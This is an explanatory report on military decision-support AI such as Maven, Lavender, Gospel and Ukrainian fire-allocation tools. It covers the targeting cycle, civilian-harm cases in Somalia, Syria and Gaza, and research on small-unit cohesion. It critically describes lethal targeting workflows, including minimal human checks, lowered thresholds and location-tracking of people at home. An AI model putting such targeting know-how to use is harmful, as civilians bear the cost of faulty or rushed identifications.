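# Decision-support AI, small-unit cohesion and command responsibility in military operations

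## What decision-support AI does and who works with it

Decision-support AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and sort data and to recommend targets, plans or actions, which a person may accept or reject. Its best-known military use is choosing what to strike. In a typical case, the software marks a building in a satellite image as a probable weapons store. A few officers at a headquarters check the identification and approve a strike. An artillery crew many kilometres away, who have never met those officers, receive the coordinates and fire. If the strike kills families living in the building, the commander above both groups may have to answer for the deaths, and may have seen the target only as one line on a long list.

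Social scientists have studied cohesion, the bond between soldiers who depend on one another in small groups, since the Second World War. Does that bond hold in the same way when part of the group's judgement comes from a program? Do people who act on a program's advice, and kill the wrong person, suffer the lasting distress that psychologists call moral injury? And can the law still hold a commander responsible when the commander's staff relied on a machine? Cohesion researchers and lawyers rarely read each other's work, and there is little direct evidence of how the software affects bonds inside a unit. The answers therefore depend largely on what the software does, at which point a person decides, and where that person sits in the army.

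### Six functions

The most detailed definition comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe a decision-support system as one that performs all of six functions:

- Ingest: the software takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, supply data, even social media and military chat, and links them in one store that it keeps up to date.
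- Generate: it draws from that store what a particular user needs. An air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and the units able to intercept them. A corps artillery officer gets likely threats, an order of priority and suggested firing units.
- Enable: users build their own displays and workflows, and can choose whether steps run side by side or one after another.
- Automate: once someone has decided, the software writes and sends the messages. The US military's Maven Smart System passes fire orders to artillery units after a human approves them.
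- Share: other authorised users see the same picture, filtered by what their clearance allows.
- Interface: the software connects directly to older systems, such as the one that controls Army and Marine artillery, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

A staff's freedom to redesign its workflows probably deserves more attention than it gets, because that freedom also lets the staff rearrange its own checks.

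Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco took Maven as their baseline, and their definition fits Maven better than it fits any other system. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use a looser definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They include any system that describes a situation, predicts what comes next or recommends an action. The looser definition is more useful here because a program that only nominates people for attack raises the same worries about judgement and blame as one that can also send a fire order.

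Decision-support software is much better at predicting physical events than human behaviour. In a separate review, CSET researchers distinguish predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A program can calculate the flight of a shell, but its prediction of what the enemy will do next stays uncertain however much data it has. By the same reasoning, a guess that a man is a fighter because he moves around a city like one is also uncertain. Confidence scores are only a partial remedy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that an image classifier can be wrong and still report high confidence.

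### The difference from autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A person may supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, but it can operate without that person. It does not have to contain AI; some classifications include landmines.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will therefore attack the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas if decision-support AI makes the same mistake, somebody has to believe it and act on it before it causes harm. Safeguards for autonomous weapons limit the types of target, the area and the duration, or give an operator a kill switch. With decision support, users need to be able to challenge, correct or ignore what they see on the screen. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026)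 argues that, across the whole debate on "military AI", a criticism of one kind of system will often not apply to another.

The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. The same equipment can therefore fall into either category depending on a setting. The distinction is also less clear for any decision-support system that sends orders automatically after approval, since a single human act separates the recommendation from the strike. If the person approving has only a few seconds and no other source of information, that act may add very little.

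A clause in the US House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, which is part of decision support, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

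### The targeting cycle

US forces choose targets through a six-phase staff process, set out in the publicly released 2018 edition of the joint doctrine *JP 3-60*. The phases can overlap and repeat. The Pentagon approved a newer version in April 2026. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, based on internal documents seen by Bloomberg, that the new version opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets. The 2018 text remains a good guide to who is supposed to do what, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) uses the same six phases.

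In phase one, the commander sets objectives and issues guidance on which targets matter most, what criteria an identification has to meet, and who may validate targets on the commander's behalf. Blanchard and Bruun call meaningful use of software at this stage more an aspiration than a reality.

Most of the desk work falls in phase two, target development. Analysts study the enemy's forces as a system, pick out candidate targets and build an electronic folder on each. The commander may then ask intelligence agencies to vet a candidate, which means checking that it matches its description in the folder. The doctrine reserves this optional step for targets with a high risk of error or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. A doubtful answer does not bind the commander, and vetting does not "reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Vetted candidates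 go on to validation, in which a board or similar body checks them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites.

Software has moved further into this phase than into any other. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven's image-recognition models find objects in satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around them for an analyst to confirm. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme behind Maven, recalls that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. These are rough figures from someone with a stake in the software, so they are better evidence of what kind of work it has replaced than of how much.

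Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an older way of working in which air planners keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different commands. If a building is added to the no-strike list and someone works from an outdated copy, civilians may die. A single shared database should reduce such mistakes, but it could presumably also spread one wrong entry to every user at once.

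In phase three, capabilities analysis, the staff match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Trained and certified people normally make that estimate, and the doctrine does not allow a decision to strike to rest on it alone. Maven can already propose and rank the aircraft or guns available for a strike, and users can compare them by time, distance and fuel. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to reliably work out which weapon, and how many, an air mission needs to produce the desired damage, and they would leave that to experienced planners.

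In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list of prioritised targets. Staff then assign forces and issue orders. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines this process at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where software passes a request from analysts to the people choosing targets, on to the firing units and back to the analysts who examine the damage. The chain of command still gives approval, but people mostly no longer relay the information themselves. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same job had once taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand.

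In phase five, units plan and carry out the attack, and have to confirm that the target's location and identity still match the folder. Phase six is damage assessment, which may lead to a recommendation for another strike. Maven already supports that assessment, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect language models to speed it up further.

Planned air strikes take about 72 hours to go from guidance to the start of execution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could shorten this considerably by drafting the daily orders and allocating aircraft to targets, much as parcel companies allocate vans to addresses. The system they propose does not yet exist.

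All of this describes deliberate targeting, which works days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the plan, and it fits the same checks into hours. Under the joint doctrine the general standard of care stays the same, but staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike it. Speed is both most valuable and most dangerous in dynamic targeting. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a related management risk, which is that leaders who watch the software move information in seconds may underestimate how much time and how many people the remaining judgements need.

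### Three rules that bind the people who approve

The law of war does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. It imposes three basic rules on those who plan and decide.

- Distinction: attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former. They may bomb a barracks, and may not bomb the school across the road.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Killing one sentry does not justify bringing down a full apartment block.
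- Precautions in attack: those responsible must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. A staff with an old photograph of a building and a drone free to look again should look again.

In the targeting cycle, validation and the no-strike list serve distinction, the estimate of civilian harm informs the commander's judgement of proportionality, and the repeated checks are precautions. Software can supply information for all three, but it can't relieve the commander of the weighing that proportionality requires.

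### Who sits at the screen

An army is organized into units of increasing size. In the US Army, a squad has about nine soldiers, and a few squads make a platoon. A company has about 100 to 200 people, a battalion several hundred, a brigade a few thousand, and a division more than ten thousand. A corps commands two or more divisions. Above these are the combatant commands, most of which run all US forces in one region of the world. "Small unit" usually means a unit up to about the size of a company, where people work face to face.

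Decision-support AI is used mostly in higher headquarters. Every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps centres its targeting cycle on the headquarters of a Marine expeditionary force, its rough equivalent of a corps, and covers lower levels in an appendix. The headquarters staff include a targeting officer, a target development officer, a current fires officer and an intelligence section. An Army course now teaches people to build their own applications and AI agents inside Maven, and the instructor quoted in the U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes the customers as "the ones in the staff sections, the staff officers". The 10th Mountain Division helped to write the curriculum, so the tools have reached divisions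 as well.

A headquarters can contain small units of its own, though. The targeting cell that Probasco studied, the team that develops and checks targets for the commander, had roughly 20 people. It matched the performance of a celebrated American cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than two thousand staff. The ratio is not a controlled measurement, because the comparison is between exercises and a real war, and Probasco's evidence came from interviews and a visit to one exercise. But whatever the exact figure, the change in size matters for cohesion because 20 people, unlike two thousand, can all know each other's names, habits and weak spots.

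Front-line troops mostly encounter the software when they receive a fire order. The joint doctrine recommends giving the unit's own planners the reasoning behind their tasking, because it helps them plan better. How far a gun crew trusts a cell it never sees depends partly on whether an automated order includes that reasoning.

Most research on cohesion concerns squads, platoons and crews at the front, who share danger, discomfort and long periods together, whereas most documented use of decision-support AI is by staff officers, who share a room and a workload and are often far from the fighting. Findings about front-line units may hold for staff officers where the cause is common to both, such as reliance on a colleague's competence, but there is little reason to expect this where the cause is shared fear. Likewise, what staff officers report about Maven is weak evidence about a rifle squad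 that has never used it.

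## Documented systems in the United States, Israel and Ukraine

Most of the public evidence about decision-support AI in war comes from three countries, and it is very uneven. A researcher has observed the US system Maven in use, but at an exercise rather than in combat. Anonymous Israeli officers have described their systems in detail, but the Israeli military denies much of what they say. Ukraine's systems are used closest to the front line, but it is often unclear which of their functions use AI.

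### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven with Google as its technology partner. Google left in 2018 after protests about its part in targeting, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, describes two main products: a set of models that detect objects in drone and satellite footage, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, a single display that combines those detections with radar, text and other feeds. Analysts and staff officers look at the display, and a commander, or someone acting for the commander, approves the strike.

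The journalist Katrina Manson writes in her book *Project Maven* that the early models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. The news site Bot Mutiny repeats these figures in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), its summary of the Airwars investigation.

The 18th Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said the test showed "the art of the possible", but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. The corps had soldiers and software engineers develop it together, so the later results probably reflect the team's experience as well as the software. A newly formed cell using the same software might do much worse.

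The well-known comparison between the corps's 20-person targeting cell in 2022 and the 2,000 people of 2003 is based on headcount, but sources describe the 2,000 differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes them as support staff whom the 2003 cell needed, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write of "a team of 2,000". If the older figure includes everybody who supported the cell, a comparable figure for 2022 should include the engineers who maintain the software, the contractors who train its models and the agencies that supply it with intelligence, which would bring the total above 20. Kahn and colleagues also credit Maven with a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting. That figure looks like the staffing ratio, 2,000 divided by 20, mistakenly applied to time.

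The ratio also doesn't measure mistakes. In an exercise, a wrong identification kills nobody and may go unnoticed. Most of the 1,980 people the software made unnecessary presumably moved data around, but some might also have caught errors.

The Pentagon has bought the Maven Smart System on a large scale. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, counted 20,000 active users in 2025. By September 2026 the number had passed 100,000, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

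Not all of the 100,000 people using Maven choose targets. The headline of Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, suggests that its uses are broadening. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands and organisations (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Small front-line units may therefore get access before long, though that would not necessarily mean they use it.

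Maven is also set to become a "program of record", an official programme with long-term funding, which locks in its use across the US military. The deputy secretary of defense announced the decision in a memo to Pentagon leaders that Reuters saw in March 2026, according to iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (2026).

The largest reported use so far is in the 2026 war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Kahn and colleagues, relying on Manson's reporting, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Its forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. A school at Minab was also struck during the war. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote on 11 March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI could turn processes of hours or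 days "into seconds". His official statement gives no figure for how long anybody looked at a particular target, which one would need to know to judge his claim about human decisions.

### Somalia, Iraq and the Barisha strike

Maven was used in combat before the Iran war. Manson dates its arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. In Somalia it went to Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were based. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

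Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Much of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes, which averaged about 0.52 deaths each. However, one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a few unusually deadly nights could change the earlier rate substantially.

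We can't tell from the comparison whether Maven caused any of this. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

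Deaths that result from the increase in strikes should not be set aside either, because Maven is designed to find more targets faster and may have contributed to that increase. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to know which strikes used AI and compare them with similar strikes that didn't, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that information. The Intercept's jointly published investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), acknowledges this limitation, although its headline suggests that AI caused the rise. Its firmer finding is that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures don't support that claim.

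A few individual strikes have a documented link to the software. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the US military's first such statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission makes this case unusually good evidence that AI contributed to a strike in which a civilian was harmed, though not that the software made the mistake.

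The best-described case is from Syria, where US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha one night in October 2019. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man called Barakat home from work at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost an arm and some of the use of his other hand.

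The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review. Shabibi reports Maven's role in the attack, citing Manson's book. The survivor's account comes from an interview with the American broadcaster NPR.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle but apparently could not explain why it was there. Somebody had to decide quickly whether three labourers were a threat to the soldiers on the ground. A commander whose own people are exposed has a strong reason to treat an unexplained vehicle as hostile. Any judgement of the decision would depend heavily on what the commander saw on the screen, if anything, and whether anybody told the commander that the detection came from an algorithm. Barisha also shows that the software's output could reach a small unit in danger as early as 2019, even if most of its users sit in headquarters.

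### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Israel's systems became widely known during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, though some are older. Fire Factory, a tool for planning air strikes, was first used in combat in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute. The later dispute is mainly about Gospel, which suggests buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender, which concerns people.

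There is little disagreement about what Gospel does. In an official account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024), Israel's military, describes it as a tool that combines data from many sources and suggests which objects an analyst should examine. The analyst must investigate the suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

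*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The inputs include intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts could once produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine then produced 100 a day. The people who had to check those targets could hardly have sped up by as much.

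Accounts of Lavender differ. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the investigation that revealed the system, is based on testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the system learns the characteristics of known militants, searches for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's rating, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

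Human Rights Watch (2024) found support for this in a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a system "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a closely related system. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers label some people as militants and the algorithm searches everybody else for people who resemble them. Nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are civilians, so it is hard to measure how often the system flags a civilian by mistake.

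The table sets the main accounts of Lavender side by side.

| | Officers in +972 Magazine | IDF | People in Dwoskin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A program that rates people as likely militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence | A program that scores people as likely militants |
| Scale | Up to 37,000 people marked | Not a list of people eligible for attack | A large volume of potential targets |
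| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm the target was male | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval | From three minutes to five hours, but sometimes only a check of sex, or no corroboration |
| Error | About 10 percent | Tools reduce the risk of error | Some leaders worried about the accuracy of the algorithms |

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one senior officer, "B.", who reported doing dozens of these checks a day, and it covers only the check on the person's identity. An assessment of expected civilian harm followed, although the officers said the army had set a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for junior militants. Their accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. Several said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for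 the first week or two. Different officers may have seen different practices, so it is risky to treat any one description as the procedure for the whole war.

Kahn and colleagues, citing Dwoskin, go too far in calling the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". Some reviews evidently took hours, but Dwoskin's sources also describe the army reducing the required human-derived intelligence from two pieces to one at the start of the war, and some poorly trained soldiers attacking people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Kahn and colleagues' further claim, that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted, is better supported. The officers in +972 Magazine said that they lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and the program then marked more people.

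Intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent had some affiliation with Hamas. A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. But if the sample was, say, 300 names, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 7 to 13 percent, and lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate. The rate also depends on who counts as Hamas, and one source said that the training data included civil defence workers. Even a correct identification could later lead to the wrong person if a militant had given the phone to a son or brother. Most importantly, the error rate leaves out everyone else in the target's house, so it does not measure the share of civilians among the dead.

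The military's denials have changed somewhat. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is very hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. In the account updated in October 2026, it makes the more defensible claim that inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying somebody as a target. That account and the officers' may both be accurate, because the military mostly sets out what the rules require and the officers describe what people did under pressure. Both sides also have interests at stake. The military faces legal proceedings over Gaza, and the officers are anonymous, which protects them from prosecution but also means they cannot be cross-examined. The officers' core claim is credible because Dwoskin's sources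 described similarly minimal checks to a different newspaper.

Where's Daddy? uses phone locations to alert an officer when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing, according to +972 Magazine. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function but did not confirm other technical details. The tool may not need AI, since ordinary software can send an alert when a phone crosses a line on a map, but its consequences are the same either way. One officer described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

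Another tool estimated how many civilians were still in an area. A soldier told Dwoskin that analysts used phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, a building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. The colour concealed how many people that could be. In a block that normally housed 40 people, green could mean ten were at home, or more if there were children without phones.

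Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders, according to Dwoskin, received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's finding from a human source's. One former senior official doubted that even the person writing the report knew the difference. If that is right, a commander could follow the approval procedure faithfully without knowing that the report relied on a machine's judgement.

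Dwoskin also reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory" early in the war, more than in a typical company and far more than Maven's 20. Former leaders of Unit 8200 complained that its shift to AI had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could take a warning straight to senior commanders. These former leaders were critics of the reorganisation, and some blamed it for the failure to foresee 7 October, but they give one of the few direct accounts of such software changing relations inside a unit.

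Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the Israeli tools were used, or what other intelligence accompanied them. So the testimony supports conclusions about how parts of the military worked in the early weeks, but not about which deaths would not have happened without the software.

### Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta

Ukraine's best-known systems are Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta. Delta gives units a shared map of the battlefield, Kropyva puts maps and artillery calculations on troops' tablets, and GIS Arta helps allocate fire missions to guns. Kahn and colleagues class all three as AI decision-support systems that combine sensor data and offer algorithmic recommendations. Their sources include Ukraine's defence ministry, which is more reliable on what the systems are meant to do than on how tired crews use them.

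Some of these systems may not qualify as AI. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review that covers the Ukrainian, American and Israeli cases, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) distinguish older decision-support software, which follows fixed rules, from systems that learn patterns from data. Their example of the older kind is software that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. They warn that it is often hard to tell which technologies a military system contains.

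When a drone crew sees an enemy gun and enters its position, software needs only a database and a network to show the gun on everybody's map. A fixed rule can then choose a battery to fire at it by discarding those that are out of range or out of shells and picking the nearest of the rest. The rule gives the same answer every time for the same data, and a gunner who doubts the answer can check it. But recognising a camouflaged gun in the drone's video takes a trained model, which may be wrong in ways that neither the crew nor the model's developers can easily explain.

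The difference between identifying a target and choosing who fires at it matters for responsibility. In this example, a person has identified the object as an enemy gun, and the software only helps decide who shoots. According to the officers, Lavender made the identification itself. An error by a fire-allocation program may waste shells or leave infantry waiting for support, but it will usually kill the wrong people only if the target's position or identity was already wrong.

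The effect on cohesion depends on who is holding the tablet, whether or not it runs AI. Troops who share a live map can compare it with what they see and hear, and may know the people who entered the information. But a program that picks the nearest free battery can pair gunners with infantry they have never met, whereas an older arrangement might have kept the same units together for months. Data on how often Ukrainian crews override such choices, and whether they do so more readily for people they know, would be more useful evidence about cohesion than further detail about the software.

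## Cohesion: what holds small units together and what it explains

If software pairs a gun crew with infantry they have never met, the army may or may not lose something important that good training can't replace. Researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about how much it matters that soldiers know each other, because they disagree about what makes soldiers stay and fight together.

Cohesion is the bond that keeps a group together and working towards a common goal, especially under strain. Horizontal cohesion joins peers, and vertical cohesion joins soldiers to their leaders. Researchers also distinguish task cohesion, a shared commitment to a goal that needs everybody's effort, from social cohesion, how much members like one another and want to spend time together.

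A howitzer crew might eat apart and never speak off duty, yet load and fire quickly because each of them wants the shells to land where the infantry needs them. If none of them trusts the lieutenant who passes on the fire orders, the crew has high task cohesion but low social and vertical cohesion. Some service members describe their own units in similar terms. "Although we don't get along we are all ready for a fight," one told Harrell and Miller, who studied the integration of women into American units in 1997.

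The remark appears in *Sexual Orientation and U.S. Military Personnel Policy*, a 2010 review by RAND, an American research organisation. The review covers most of the measurements in this field. At the time, the US military barred gay men and lesbians from serving openly, and the law behind the ban named unit cohesion as a reason. Evidence that soldiers can fight well without liking one another therefore weakened the case for the ban. Robert MacCoun, who co-wrote the review's chapter on cohesion, had argued since 1993 that they can. RAND's reading may still be right, but on the contested points it represents one side of the debate.

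RAND treats trust as another separate concept. Soldiers choose different colleagues for a risky mission and for going on leave, so they evidently distinguish dependable people from likeable ones. A group's confidence in itself also differs from cohesion. In a study of 648 US Air Force officers, that confidence predicted team performance better than cohesion did.

### What kept soldiers going in the Second World War

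The sociologist Samuel Stouffer led the US Army's wartime research on soldiers' attitudes, which he and his colleagues published in *The American Soldier* (1949). The book draws on more than 200 studies, according to the US Social Science Research Council. The researchers asked combat veterans what had mattered most in making them want to keep going and do as well as they could. The most common answer was ending the task, at 39 percent, while only 14 percent named solidarity with the group.

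These numbers are surprising for a study that people remember as proof that soldiers fight for their friends. *Why They Fight*, a US Army War College study of the Iraq war (Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, 2003), interprets the answer given by the 39 percent as wanting to end the war and go home, and so treats ties to the group as the main motive for fighting. RAND cites the same figures to question whether social cohesion was the main motive. Neither reading is very secure. A man who wants to go home isn't necessarily committed to his platoon's objective, so the 39 percent are poor evidence for task cohesion, and almost half the men gave neither answer.

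The result also depends on the question. When the researchers asked what had helped soldiers in combat, the thought of not letting the other men down ranked second, after prayer. The military writer Dinter reports nearly the same 39 and 14 percent, but found that answers showing strong attachment to the group rose to 80 percent on less specific questions, such as whether soldiers took pride in their unit. Pride in a unit is not the same as willingness to risk one's life for its members, however. The safest conclusion is that comrades helped most soldiers endure combat, but that fewer gave them as their reason for fighting.

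Stouffer found that officers and enlisted men attached little importance to patriotism or the aims of the war. He also found a strong taboo among combat soldiers against flag-waving talk, which makes the first finding harder to interpret because men may have kept their patriotism to themselves.

In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used evidence from prisoners of war to try to explain why many German soldiers had kept fighting after Germany had obviously lost. They attributed it mainly to the primary group, a small group with close, lasting, personal ties, which for an infantryman meant his squad or section. As long as this group and the formations supporting it met a soldier's physical needs, gave him affection and esteem, made him feel powerful and kept his relations with authority in order, he worried less about himself and went on fighting. Once the group broke up,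 he surrendered more easily.

Shils and Janowitz wrote that the esteem had to come from officers as well as comrades, so their theory includes vertical cohesion. It also includes supplies. A squad of close friends without food or a competent lieutenant would not meet their conditions, although people often cite the article as a theory of friendship.

They gave Nazi convictions very little weight, though they did note a secondary loyalty to Hitler. Other investigators heard a broader range of motives from prisoners. According to the historian Fritz, in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016), a wartime article by Peter Weidenreich, also based on interrogations, listed comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler together. Prisoners had an obvious reason to play down their Nazism to Allied interrogators, so their interviews were likely to understate ideology.

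Roger Little watched an American rifle company in combat for several months during the Korean War and found that what he called "buddy relations" were critical to basic survival. His evidence comes from only one company, but he saw how the men behaved and relied less on what they said about themselves.

### Marshall's ratio of fire

S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who served as an army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than 15 to 20 percent of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. This is the most famous number in the field, and Marshall attributed it to an inborn resistance to killing. He thought that men who worked a machine gun together would reliably fight while individual riflemen mostly would not, and that having a comrade nearby kept an infantryman going. If the number were right, it would be strong evidence that soldiers need one another to fight.

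Marshall said he had learned all this from group interviews with rifle companies soon after combat. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, gives the number of companies as more than 600, while an article on History News Network gives it as 400, each of about 125 soldiers. The military historian Roger Spiller compared the higher figure with Marshall's own estimate of how long a group interview took, and found that Marshall would have had to keep interviewing well into the postwar years. Spiller also searched Marshall's papers and found nothing to support the claims. He concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". John Westover, who accompanied Marshall in Europe, could not recall him asking soldiers whether they had fired.

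A later witness supports Spiller. In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) published an interview with Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan saw Marshall talk to small groups of enlisted men in sandbagged bunkers for an hour or two and take a few cryptic notes. He thought this was an effective way to reconstruct a fight, but the question of who had fired came up only incidentally, and Marshall did not press it. Chambers concludes that the famous figure was probably a guess. Brennan's testimony is weaker evidence than Spiller's arithmetic, because he was recalling two or three visits fifty years later, and from a different war.

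Engen also shows that the number would prove little even if it were accurate. Marshall could have interviewed most companies about only one action, so he could not know whether the same men held back every time or different men did. The men may also have had good reasons not to fire. Canadian infantry training in the same war taught soldiers to hold their fire until it would count, because shooting early wasted ammunition and gave away their position. Canadian officers whose battle reports commented on the amount of rifle fire typically complained that there was too much.

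Marshall's percentage is therefore not a sound basis for claims about cohesion. His remark about the nearness of a comrade is an experienced observer's opinion, and Stouffer's surveys are better evidence for that view.

### Losses, ideology and self-interest

The primary-group theory assumes that the group lasts long enough to matter. In *Hitler's Army*, Bartov concentrates on the war against the Soviet Union, where the vast majority of German troops fought for most of the war. He argues that units there lost men too fast for primary groups to explain the army's endurance. In his account, ideology mattered much more, driving the troops both to fight with extraordinary resilience and to commit unprecedented crimes.

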